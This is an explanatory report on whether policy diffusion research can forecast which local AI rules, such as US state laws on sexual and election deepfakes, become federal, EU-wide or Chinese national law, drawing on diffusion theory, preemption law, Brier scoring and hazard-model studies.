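# Can policy diffusion research predict which local AI rules become national law?

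## What it means for a local rule to become national law

American states, EU member states and Chinese cities often regulate a technology before the government above them does. Some of these local rules later become law for the whole country or the whole EU, while others stay local. Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments policy diffusion, and most of their research explains past cases. Before testing whether this research can also predict which local rules will be adopted at the higher level, one has to define what counts as adoption and what makes a forecast right or wrong.

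Two American rules on deepfakes (images, audio or video fabricated or altered to look real, usually with AI) illustrate the problem. The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) extended the state's "revenge porn" statute in March 2019 to cover nude images of a recognisable person "created by any means whatsoever". MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists Virginia as the first state to address nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Other states followed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Congress passed the act on 28 April 2025 and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including AI-made "digital forgeries", and requires online platforms to remove such images within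 48 hours of a valid request.

Texas and California enacted the first laws against election deepfakes in 2019. By June 2026, 31 states had such laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of them require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain election deepfakes even when labeled. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Two Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a federal ban in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026), but there was still no federal standard in October. Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026) describes candidates turning to cease-and-desist letters and state complaints instead.

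The two rules look similar at state level. MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* put the number of states with criminal laws parallel to the federal offence at 31, and 31 states now have election-deepfake laws. Party doesn't explain much at state level either. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election-deepfake bills reports that every state election-deepfake law passed with bipartisan support. A forecaster who only counted states would have no reason to expect one rule to become federal law before the other.

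### Who can make the higher-level rule

In the United States, a bill becomes federal law when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Most contested bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a bill that no senator opposes can pass without that vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). Federal agencies can also write binding rules, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

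In the EU, the member states are the local level, and the equivalent of national law is EU-wide law. With narrow exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose it. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member governments sit, then amend and adopt the proposal together. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The result is either a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which each member state must turn into its own law. Much EU technology law rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. Differences between national rules therefore give the EU legal as well as political grounds to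 act.

In China, three kinds of central rules bind nationwide, so all three count as national law here. The first is laws, most of which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passes between the Congress's annual sessions. The second is administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, which is the cabinet. The third is departmental rules, issued by ministries and agencies. Much technology regulation takes this third form, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments, so a forecaster who followed only the National People's Congress would miss much of it. The central government can also authorise a city to test a rule, in which case the "local" rule was partly central from the start.

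### Diffusion, preemption, floors and ceilings

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another government adopts it. This wording follows a definition that Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, takes from the sociologist David Strang. Gilardi points out that a policy's spread alone does not establish diffusion, which requires governments to influence each other. Most of the 31 states with election-deepfake laws adopted them in 2024 or later, after convincing fakes had become cheap to make. The states may have copied one another, or each may have reacted to the same new tools, and a map of adoptions would look the same either way.

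Whether state laws cause a federal law matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist. If 30 state laws and a federal law all result from the same public alarm, the state laws can still help predict the federal one. But causation matters a great deal to an advocate who hopes that winning one more state will make Congress act.

Diffusion is horizontal when a policy spreads between governments at the same level. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), written by political scientist Andrew Karch for the Center for the Study of Federalism, gives the example of state lotteries, which spread partly because legislators saw residents crossing state lines to buy tickets. No federal lottery followed. Diffusion is upward when a policy spreads from a lower level of government to a higher one. Gilardi's example is environmental standards that California introduced and the federal government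 later adopted.

Under this definition, a local rule can lower the chance of adoption at a higher level of government as well as raise it. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested whether city antismoking laws made state action more likely (a snowball effect) or less likely (a pressure-valve effect). They found that policies do move up from cities to states, but that the relationship depends on state politics. Wide local adoption therefore does not guarantee adoption at a higher level.

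A local rule counts as scaled up when the higher level has adopted a binding rule with the same target and the same main duty. Federal law on intimate images shows why both parts of that test are needed. In 2022 Congress gave victims of nonconsensual pornography a federal right to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not explicitly address digitally altered images and that it is unsettled whether the right covers them. It would therefore have been unclear in 2022 whether a 2021 prediction of a federal rule against sexual deepfakes had come true. The 2025 Act explicitly covers AI-made forgeries and forbids publishing them, so it clearly meets the test.

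Preemption occurs when a higher-level law displaces lower-level laws on the same matter, whether or not it sets a rule of its own. For example, California's AB 2655 was partly displaced by a federal law that contains no rule about election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* onwards, the federal judge John Mendez held in August 2025 that the law was preempted, as applied to X and Rumble, by Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

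Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2839, but on First Amendment grounds. Congress can still enact a rule that is preempted at the state level, whereas a free-speech ruling casts doubt on the federal version too. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (Heller, 2026) attributes the recent defeats of deepfake laws in California and Hawaii to their lack of exemptions for satire, so a federal law with those exemptions might survive.

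When a higher level of government writes its own rule, that rule can be a floor, which lets lower governments be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is a floor. Its criminal part ends with a clause under which nothing in it limits "the application of any other relevant law", and WashU Law's *Explicit Images* confirms that the Act does not preempt state laws on AI-made intimate images. EU lawyers call floors minimum harmonisation and ceilings maximum harmonisation.

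### Four outcomes to tell apart

| Outcome | Does the higher level adopt the rule? | Can a lower government keep a stricter one? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted as a floor | Yes | Yes | Sexual deepfakes, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Adopted as a ceiling | Yes | No | Catastrophic-risk duties in a June 2026 House draft, if Congress passed it |
| Blocked without a replacement | No | No | California's AB 2655, as applied to X and Rumble |
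| Left local | No | Yes | Labels on AI-made campaign ads |

Only the floor and the ceiling count as scaling up. "Will Congress act on this?" is a poor forecasting question because three of the four rows would count as a yes, and people on opposite sides of a state law would welcome different ones. A company that wants to avoid fifty sets of rules may be satisfied with a ceiling or a block, while the state's legislators may consider a block the worst result.

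A single bill can also produce different outcomes for different rules. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the House draft, from one Republican and one Democrat, would require large AI developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models for three years. The main duty in a state law on catastrophic-risk disclosure would become federal law, but states could not require more of model developers during the ban. A state law that imposed some other duty on model development would be unenforceable for those three years.

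### Scoring a forecast

To be scored, a forecast must specify a rule, an outcome, a date and a probability. An example is "There is a 5% chance that federal law will require labels on AI-made campaign ads by 3 January 2027", the day the present Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire. A forecast such as "Congress will probably do something about deepfakes" is too vague to be proved wrong.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtract the outcome from the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

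Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can score 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time.

The base rate is the share of all comparable local rules that were ever scaled up, and a useful forecast must score better than simply predicting that rate every time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Congress scales up 3 of 100 state laws, and a forecaster says "3%" for each. The squared errors are 0.97² for each of the three successes, or 2.82 in total, and 0.03² for each of the 97 others, or 0.09 in total. They average 0.029, where lower is better. That is far better than the 0.25 from saying "50%" every time, yet it requires no knowledge of any particular law. Saying "0%" every time scores 0.030, almost as good.

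A model has to score below 0.029, and picking the right laws isn't enough to do that. Suppose a model flags ten laws, including all three successes, and gives the other ninety 0%. If it puts 30% on each flagged law, it scores 0.021. If it puts 60% on each, it scores 0.030, worse than the 0.029 baseline, because 60% is too confident when only three of the ten succeed.

Forecasters have to calculate the 3% themselves, which requires a list of every comparable local rule, including those that failed. The denominator problem is that people rarely compile such lists, because few write histories of failed rules. Public Citizen's tracker is an exception at the state level, since it records bills that failed as well as those that passed. It has 14 entries for New York, of which two became law and 12 failed, and eight for Iowa, none of which became law.

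Even with a complete list, researchers must choose what counts as one rule. Ballotpedia counted 64 state laws related to deepfakes in roughly the first half of 2025, on subjects ranging from sexual images to fraud and property rights. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took up a modest share of them if each law counts as a rule, and a much larger share if each subject does. Neither choice is wrong, but a base rate calculated one way can't be used to score forecasts made the other way. The denominator should also include rules like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in May 2026, weeks before its effective date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A researcher who listed only laws in force would leave it out.

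The same difficulty affects studies that compare a handful of successes with a handful of failures. If an indicator is present in 80% of the rules that became national law and 20% of those that did not, then in a sample with equal numbers of each, a rule with the indicator has an 80% chance of being a success. Where only 3 in 100 rules succeed, that chance drops to about 11%. The indicator is still useful, since 11% is nearly four times the base rate, but the balanced sample greatly overstates the chance of success.

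### Eight indicators

Eight signs are candidates for that job. An observer can look for each of them before the higher level acts.

1. Breadth: how many states have the rule.
2. Bipartisan adoption: both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have it.
3. Conflicting duties: state rules differ for a product that companies sell nationwide.
4. Industry demand: the regulated companies ask for a federal rule.
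5. State champion: officials or advocates from an adopting state campaign for the rule in Washington.
6. Narrow harm: the rule targets one specific harm that no organised group defends.
7. Federal carrier: an existing agency, statute or must-pass bill can carry the rule.
8. State deadline: a demanding state law is about to take effect.

The date of each measurement matters as much as the result. Ballotpedia's count of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 in January 2025 to 45 in July, and the president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in between. A researcher who measured the rule's breadth that summer would have included as many as 13 states that a forecaster could not have counted in January. Some of the late adopters may have been following the federal government's lead, since national statutes also influence what states adopt, as Gilardi notes.

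## What theory says makes a rule spread upward

Each of the eight indicators needs a reason behind it, because indicators chosen only to fit a few remembered successes may well fail on the next case. Political scientists have tried to explain why governments copy one another, and legal scholars have tried to explain why companies sometimes ask Congress to regulate them. Neither group set out to forecast particular laws, so a forecaster has to adapt their theories.

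### The four mechanisms, seen from Washington

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four ways one government's policy can affect another's choice. Learning means adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere. Economic competition means weighing what a place would lose to its neighbours or gain from them. Imitation means copying a government that officials want to resemble, whether or not the policy works. Coercion means pressure from another government through grant conditions, sanctions or overriding laws. Shipan and Volden found signs of all four in the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000.

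Those cities were watching other cities or taking orders from their states, whereas Congress would be watching the states. Learning is the mechanism that carries over most easily, because members of Congress can wait to see how a state law turns out. Since success is hard to measure, officials often assume a policy works if many governments have adopted it and few have abandoned it. Shipan and Volden therefore measure the opportunity to learn, which grows as more governments try a policy and as the policy covers more people. By this reasoning, a forecaster should count the residents a rule covers as well as the states that adopted it, and should treat repeals as a sign that the rule is less likely to spread.

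Competition for business pushes rules upward indirectly, through the states. A state that wants to restrict a product may fear that companies will leave for a laxer neighbour, and a federal minimum removes that fear. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, use this "race to the bottom" to help explain why highly polluted states led the campaign for federal air-quality standards. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues instead that older industrial states were already moving towards regulation, and that a federal minimum gave them an advantage over less developed states that would otherwise have escaped the cost. On either account, the officials who ask Washington for a rule should come from states that already have it.

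Imitation probably matters least in spreading rules upward. In Shipan and Volden's study of cities, small cities copied their nearest bigger neighbour, and this effect faded faster than the others. Congress has no bigger neighbour inside the country to copy, and many of its members would lose votes by making the United States look more like California.

Coercion mostly runs from higher levels of government to lower ones. Congress can threaten to withhold a state's highway money, and no state has a comparable threat against Congress. But a state can impose costs on companies, which can then lobby Congress, and much of the legal theory concerns this indirect route.

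### Snowball or pressure valve

When ten states have passed a rule, Congress could be more likely to pass it or less likely. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden give reasons for both possibilities, though they write about cities and states.

Local laws can spread upward because their adoption shows legislators that a policy is politically safe and gives them something popular to claim credit for. Residents of places without the law start to ask for it. Businesses under the law also want their competitors covered. For example, a restaurant owner who has to ban smoking worries about customers driving to the next town, and a statewide ban removes that worry.

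Local rules can also act as a pressure valve, because the people who care most about a problem tend to live in the places that act first. Once they win at home, they turn to other issues, the remaining problem is smaller, and higher-level legislators hear less about it.

The pressure-valve effect, in which laws passed at a lower level reduce demand for a higher-level law, has no counterpart in the spread of laws between states, because a law in Ohio does nothing for people in Indiana. A forecaster who applies findings about state-to-state spread to Congress will therefore tend to overestimate how much wide adoption by states raises the chance of a national law.

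Shipan and Volden expect local adoption of a policy to make adoption by a higher legislature more likely when that legislature is professional, with good salaries, large staffs and long sessions, and when the policy has strong advocates at the higher level. Their antismoking data supported both conditions. Only the strength of advocates can help predict which local rules Congress will adopt, because it varies from rule to rule, while Congress is highly professional whatever the bill.

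They also mention, without testing it, that a snowball is more likely where local powers are limited, because a local win is only partial there. Sexual deepfakes fit this description. A state could punish the person who made the image, but Section 230 left it little power over the platform that hosted it, so advocates still had a reason to lobby Congress.

Even when a snowball effect occurs, it can take years. Beland, Medrano and Rocco (2018), in *Federalism and the Politics of Bottom-Up Social Policy Diffusion*, followed three local programmes that set off national debates. Massachusetts reformed health insurance in 2006, and Congress passed a law modelled partly on it in 2010. Mexico City introduced a universal pension in 2001, and the lower house of Mexico's Congress approved a federal one in 2014. Quebec's subsidised child care, from the late 1990s, shaped a Canadian federal debate, but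 the attempt to build a national system on it failed. A forecast with a two-year deadline would have missed all three outcomes, including the two votes in favour of a national programme. The cases can't show how often local programmes succeed, because the study covered only programmes that had already reached the national agenda.

### Two formal models

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, built a model to check whether the usual evidence that governments learn from each other really shows learning. In the model, governments choose between the existing policy and an experimental one in each of two periods. They know how liberal or conservative each policy is, but they don't know how well the experimental one works until some government tries it.

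In one version of the model, governments learn only from their own trials, and in the other they also learn from each other's. Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of graduate students' notes, describes two implications. Strongly liberal or conservative governments choose on ideology whatever the results, so only moderates really experiment, dropping the policy if it disappoints. When governments can watch one another, fewer of them experiment, because they lose nothing by waiting for a neighbour's result.

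The two versions produce such similar patterns that Volden and colleagues conclude that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could come from governments that ignored each other. A simulation by Christian Adam supports this conclusion, showing that researchers who infer diffusion from clusters of adoption can find it where there is none.

The model also implies that a small number of adopters in a rule's first years is weak evidence against the rule, because a state without a law may be waiting for results rather than opposed to it.

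Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2015, add a central government. Two states disagree about the ideal policy. The game then has three stages:

1. Each state picks a version of the policy to develop.
2. Each state decides whether to pay a cost, k, to test its version. A test succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1.
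3. Both states see the results, and each adopts one of the two versions. A state loses more the further the adopted version lies from its ideal.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a policy test succeeds with probability p = 1/3 and costs k = 1/4. A state on its own would run the test, because it gains 0.33 on average and pays 0.25. If a neighbour is testing an identical policy, the state's own test matters only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22. That is less than 0.25, so the state would rather wait and copy. Each state foresees this and develops a version that the other would dislike copying, to push the other into testing. States that are free to choose therefore diverge, and can end up with versions more extreme than either wants.

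With a central government, the third stage changes. A median voter, whose views nobody knows in advance, picks one version for both states. A version that passed its test beats one that didn't, and if the results are equal, the version closer to the median voter wins. A state that runs no test risks having its neighbour's policy forced on it, and a moderate version has a better chance of winning. If the two states' ideals are far enough apart, both choose versions closer to the centre.

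In theory, the rules that go national should be tested and moderate. But Callander and Harstad assume that the centre imposes a common rule. Their model covers only which local rule the centre chooses, while most forecasts about Congress depend on whether it will act at all. The prediction of moderation also weakens as the number of states grows, because each has more neighbours to copy from.

### Why companies ask for federal rules

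In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that inconsistent state laws can lead an industry to lobby for federal regulation. Their evidence, as DeShazo and Freeman recount, was the first significant federal air-pollution laws, which the car and soft-coal industries sought partly to escape a growing number of strict and differing state laws.

DeShazo and Freeman call this defensive preemption. They add that state laws also leave supporters of regulation unsatisfied, because a state cannot solve a national problem alone. When both sides go to Congress at once, the issue reaches what they call the "regulatory sweet spot". In 2007 they thought climate policy was there, and that US climate legislation would probably soon include cap-and-trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. But both sides can want a federal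 law and still disagree about what it should say. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not enacted one since.

Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that members of Congress tend to avoid divisive issues because they represent a large and varied population. They leave those issues to agencies and concentrate on services for constituents. A state law that burdens a business gives that business a reason to press Congress to act, so state politicians can put a subject on the agenda that Congress would rather ignore.

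Hills concludes that courts should be slow to read preemption into federal statutes that don't clearly require it, because a company that a court has freed from state law has no reason to go to Congress. Once a judge had held that Section 230 displaced California's AB 2655 for X and Rumble, for example, neither company needed a new federal law to escape it. A court victory for industry should therefore lower the estimated chance of a federal rule.

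### When does a company want federal law?

Suppose a company pays $2 million for every state whose rule differs from the others, and one federal rule replacing them all would cost it $9 million. Four such states cost it $8 million, so it prefers the state rules, but five cost it $10 million, so it prefers the federal rule. In general, it prefers the federal rule when the number of such states exceeds the federal cost divided by the cost per state, which here is 4.5.

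When the company would support a federal law depends heavily on the kind of law. The fifth-state result holds for a ceiling. If Congress passes a floor and the five states keep their own rules, the company could pay as much as $19 million, so it would oppose the bill. If Congress might block the state rules without replacing them, the company would pay nothing under that outcome and would want it as soon as the first state adopted a rule.

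A lobbying campaign that costs $3 million and works half the time is worth starting only when half the saving exceeds $3 million, which happens when the eighth state passes a law. But a company that faces three state laws and expects ten may start earlier.

All of this assumes that the company complies state by state, but often it can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. Political scientists call this the "California effect", a term David Vogel popularised in the 1990s with California's car-emission standards in mind. Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* cites California's rule that eggs sold in the state must come from hens with room to spread their wings, wherever the hens live.

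The table shows the company's cheapest option without a federal law, in millions of dollars. The federal rule would still cost 9.

| States with differing rules | Must comply state by state | Can follow the strictest rule nationwide for 7 | Can follow the strictest rule nationwide for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 7 | 12 |

If following the strictest rule costs 7, the company won't want the federal rule, however many states act. If it costs 12, the company still wants the federal rule once five states have acted, but getting it saves the company at most 3.

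Some companies sell one product that they can't vary by state. The first strict state then costs them 12 at once, so they want the federal rule immediately. In *Federal Preemption*, Greve objects on principle that where preemption is rare, the strictest regulator, possibly a single state, governs everyone's transactions. So the number of states that triggers industry demand for a federal rule could be five, one or none, depending on the product.

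The California effect works only when rules differ in strictness. If one state requires a notice that another forbids, no single version of a product can satisfy both. A company that already follows the strictest rule everywhere may support a federal copy of it, because the copy would add nothing to its costs and would make its competitors pay too.

### From the theories to the eight indicators

| Indicator | Why it should raise the chance of a federal rule | Why it might not |
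|---|---|---|
| 1. Breadth | More evidence to learn from; snowball effect | Pressure valve effect; one large state may be enough |
| 2. Bipartisan adoption | Politicians learn more readily from their own party | No theory above gives a reason |
| 3. Conflicting duties | Companies want a single rule | Little effect if one strict version satisfies every state |
| 4. Industry demand | Companies force the issue onto the agenda | They may want a block and no rule |
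| 5. State champion | Advocates carry local results upward; early states want rivals bound | Advocates who have won at home may stop |
| 6. Narrow harm | Members of Congress can act without a fight | No company has a reason to raise the issue |
| 7. Federal carrier | Shared powers ease adoption | No theory above gives a reason |
| 8. State deadline | Costs become imminent | Companies may get the state to delay or repeal |

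The theories disagree most about breadth, meaning how a rule's adoption by many states or cities affects its chance of becoming national law. *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation* (Glicksman and Levy 2007) gives a reason to doubt that breadth is a good sign, noting that environmentalists turned to the states because the federal government was unreceptive. If that is common, a long list of state laws partly reflects federal unwillingness to act. Wide adoption could also both build momentum for a national law (the snowball) and relieve pressure for one (the valve), and the two effects could cancel out on average. A statistical study could then find no effect of breadth even though both were present, and a forecaster would need to know which was stronger for the rule at hand.

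Some experimental evidence supports the idea that bipartisan adoption helps a rule spread. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Volden and his colleagues showed municipal officials accounts of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies. Officials who disliked a policy on ideological grounds were less willing to learn about it, unless the account stressed that it had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. Wanting to read more about a zoning policy is very different from voting for a federal bill, but the result suggests that a rule found only in Democratic states will interest fewer Republicans than its merits would predict.

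The federal carrier has the weakest basis in theory. Beland and colleagues suggest that policies move upward more easily where the national and lower governments share authority over a subject. The rest of the case for Indicator 7 comes from how Congress works. Neither formal model includes committees, a 60-vote threshold or spending bills with deadlines.

Industry demand and narrow harm are indicators of different routes to national law. On the route Hills describes, a state law hurts a business, and the business takes the dispute to Congress. A rule against a narrow harm that nobody defends passes because no one opposes it, but someone other than a company has to raise it. Few rules will have both indicators, so adding up all eight could underrate a rule that is strong on one route. Industry demand also needs more than a yes-or-no score, because a company that asks for "a national standard"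 may be hoping that Congress will block state laws.

How a state deadline affects a company's lobbying depends on what kind of cost the company faces. If most of the cost is a one-time product redesign, a federal law saves the company little once it has complied, so its interest in Congress should peak in the months before the state law takes effect and then fall. During those months it can also lobby the state, which may be easier to persuade than Congress. A forecaster who saw the deadline in Colorado's AI Act only as pressure on Congress would have missed the state's own repeal of the act.

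## Statistical studies of how laws spread between US states

Political scientists have recorded hundreds of laws spreading from state to state but far fewer moving from the states to Congress, so most of their statistics describe spread between states. This work is mainly relevant to Indicators 1 and 2, which are how many states are likely to adopt a rule and whether those states will include both Republican and Democratic ones.

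### From a ranking of states to a hazard model

In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1969) ranked states by scoring how early each tended to adopt 88 policies. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) recount that the field later moved away from the score, partly because critics doubted that it was comparable across policies and periods. A state can act early on highway safety and late on welfare, and a single average hides that difference.

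Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, modelled the adoption of a single policy, the state lottery. Earlier researchers had explained adoption either by a state's own economy and politics or by what its neighbours had done. They combined the two explanations in one equation and found support for both.

They used event history analysis to fit a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a state without the policy adopts it in a given year. The data have one row for each state in each year. The outcome is 0 in every year that a state does not adopt the policy and 1 in the year it does, after which the state is dropped from the data. If 2 of 48 states adopt a policy in its first year and 4 of the remaining 46 in its second, the hazard is 4% in the first year and 9% in the second. A regression estimates how the hazard varies with a state's traits and with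 other states' choices. The analysis includes states that have not adopted the policy in every year, whereas a tally of adopters would leave them out.

Caudill, Ford and Mixon (1995), in *A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption*, found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if a bordering state had one. But *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, which reworks Berry and Berry's lottery data, points out that most diffusion studies had ignored basic choices such as how the chance of adoption changes over time. The main problem is that the number of neighbours with a policy can only go up. If every state becomes more willing to run a lottery over time, and the equation has no term for time, that trend will appear as an effect of neighbours.

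### What DellaVigna and Kim measured

The broadest recent study, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025) by the economists DellaVigna and Kim, analysed 602 policies in the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. The subjects range from bicycle helmets to same-sex marriage. Of these policies, 549 came from the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database (SPID), which merges older collections and lists the year each state adopted each of more than 700 policies. The other 53 came from working papers by economists.

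For each state that does not yet have a policy, the model estimates the probability P of adopting it that year:

log(P / (1 − P)) = policy baseline + effect of the state's own traits + Σ (coefficient × similarity measure)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so economists call this a logit model. Four similarity measures compare the states that have already adopted the policy with the state that is still deciding. They cover geography; population and economy; the Republican share of the presidential vote; and party control of the state government. For party control, a state's peers are the states in the same category, with the governorship and both chambers held by Democrats, all three held by Republicans, or control divided. For the other three measures, its peers are the most similar third of states.

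Each measure compares the number of adopters among a state's peers with the number expected if adoption were random. It equals the probability that chance would have produced fewer adopters among the peers, minus the probability that it would have produced more. Suppose 16 states have a policy. If 5 of them are among the 15 states nearest to Ohio, which is about the number expected by chance, the geography measure for Ohio is 0.01. If 10 of them are, the measure is 0.998. A value near −1 means that far fewer of Ohio's neighbours have adopted the policy than expected by chance.

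Because all four measures run from −1 to +1, their coefficients are comparable:

| Earlier adoption by states similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control (states under one party) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

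Geography mattered throughout. The two political measures mattered little until the 1990s but now matter most. The 0.64 applies only to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. For states with divided government, the figure is 0.64 − 0.90 = −0.26, and DellaVigna and Kim conclude that these states do not follow one another.

### From a coefficient to a probability

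In the 2010s data, a state without a given policy adopted it in about 5% of years. The party coefficient of 0.64 multiplies the odds of adoption (0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053) by e^0.64, or 1.90, which raises the yearly probability to about 9%. The chance of adopting within five years is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) at the 5% yearly rate and 38% at the 9% rate.

If the party measure is −1, because the adopters nearly all belong to the other party, the yearly chance falls to 2.7% and the five-year chance to 13%. If all four measures are at +1, the figures are 23% and 73%. So the model can separate likely adopters from unlikely ones fairly sharply, but mostly in lopsided cases. (The arithmetic treats 5% as the chance when the measures are neutral, and holds the measures still for five years.)

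The chance that a second state copies a brand-new AI law is probably well below 5%, though. DellaVigna and Kim left out policies that ended with fewer than five adopters or that spread over less than three years, and they stopped following each policy after its last recorded adoption. Those choices are sensible for studying how policies spread, but they remove most of the failures.

### Why party control matters more than it did

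To check whether states under the same party simply have voters who want the same things, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views, and migration between states as a rough stand-in for the flow of information. With these controls, the coefficients for the years since 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29 for presidential vote and from 0.22 to 0.09 for geography, but only from 0.58 to 0.55 for party control. The researchers read this as a sign that party organisations now drive the pattern more than voters do.

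They also examined what happens when one party gains control of a whole state government, and this part of the study has the best claim to show cause and effect. Since 1990, such a switch has raised a state's chance of adopting a policy that leans toward the new majority by about 2 percentage points, relative to a policy that leans the other way. It had no effect before 1990, and none in either period on policies with no partisan lean. If Congress works similarly, which nobody has established, a change of majority in Washington should matter a lot for a rule that only Democratic states have adopted and very little for one that states of both parties have adopted.

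These results give little support to the theory that states learn from how well policies work elsewhere. Among policies that economists had evaluated, party control predicted the spread of those that worked (0.59) about as well as the spread of those that did not (0.62). Perhaps legislators learn from results only within their own party, as the experiment with municipal officials suggested. Either way, evidence that a state's AI law works may do little to help it spread to states controlled by the other party.

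### Which states go first, and how fast others follow

DellaVigna and Kim call a state an innovator if it adopts a policy in the policy's first year. California ranks first, but Texas and Florida are in the middle, and small Connecticut is near the top. The share of a state's people living in cities predicts innovation, but its population and income do not. Since 1990, a state's presidential vote has predicted whether the new laws it introduces lean left or right.

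Boehmke and Skinner's ranking of general innovativeness also puts California first. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012), Boehmke describes California as 50% more innovative than the second-ranked state, with Mississippi last. But the states likely to follow California have changed. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a policy that California introduces in 2000. The policy spreads mainly through the West with coefficients from the 1990s, but to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast with those from the 2010s, which also make Utah and Arizona less likely to adopt it.

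Laws also spread faster than they used to, up to about 20 states. Among policies introduced in the 1980s and 1990s, 22% had between 11 and 20 adopters by their tenth year, compared with 37% of those introduced since 2000. The share that passed 20 adopters did not change significantly. The recent group has only 46 policies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits the party result, since a rule can now reach fifteen states quickly even if only states run by one party adopt it. A count in the teens is therefore weaker evidence of broad support than it was in 1985. Passing twenty adopters, or winning adoption in a first state run by the other party, is stronger evidence.

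The shape of a policy's adoption curve can also help a forecaster judge why states adopted it. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted a model from marketing research to 81 policies to separate states that react to a shared outside push from states that copy each other. If a fifth of the remaining states react to an outside push each year, 10 of 50 adopt in the first year, 8 in the second and about 6 in the third, so the curve is steep at first and then flattens. Copying produces an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Boushey found curves that were steep from the start where the federal government had intervened directly in state policy, and steep S-curves where a policy was simple and widely popular. A forecaster who sees twenty states adopt a rule within two years should therefore check whether the federal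 government prompted them, because if it did, the states are following national policy rather than leading it.

### Do the same patterns hold for AI bills?

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, used a hazard model to study the adoption of state AI laws. Of the 181 bills they listed from 2018 to 2022, 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. They were more likely to do so when Democrats controlled the whole state government, though this result was significant only at the loose 10% level. Laws in bordering or ideologically similar states had no detectable effect, whereas Berry and Berry found that neighbouring states influenced the adoption of lotteries.

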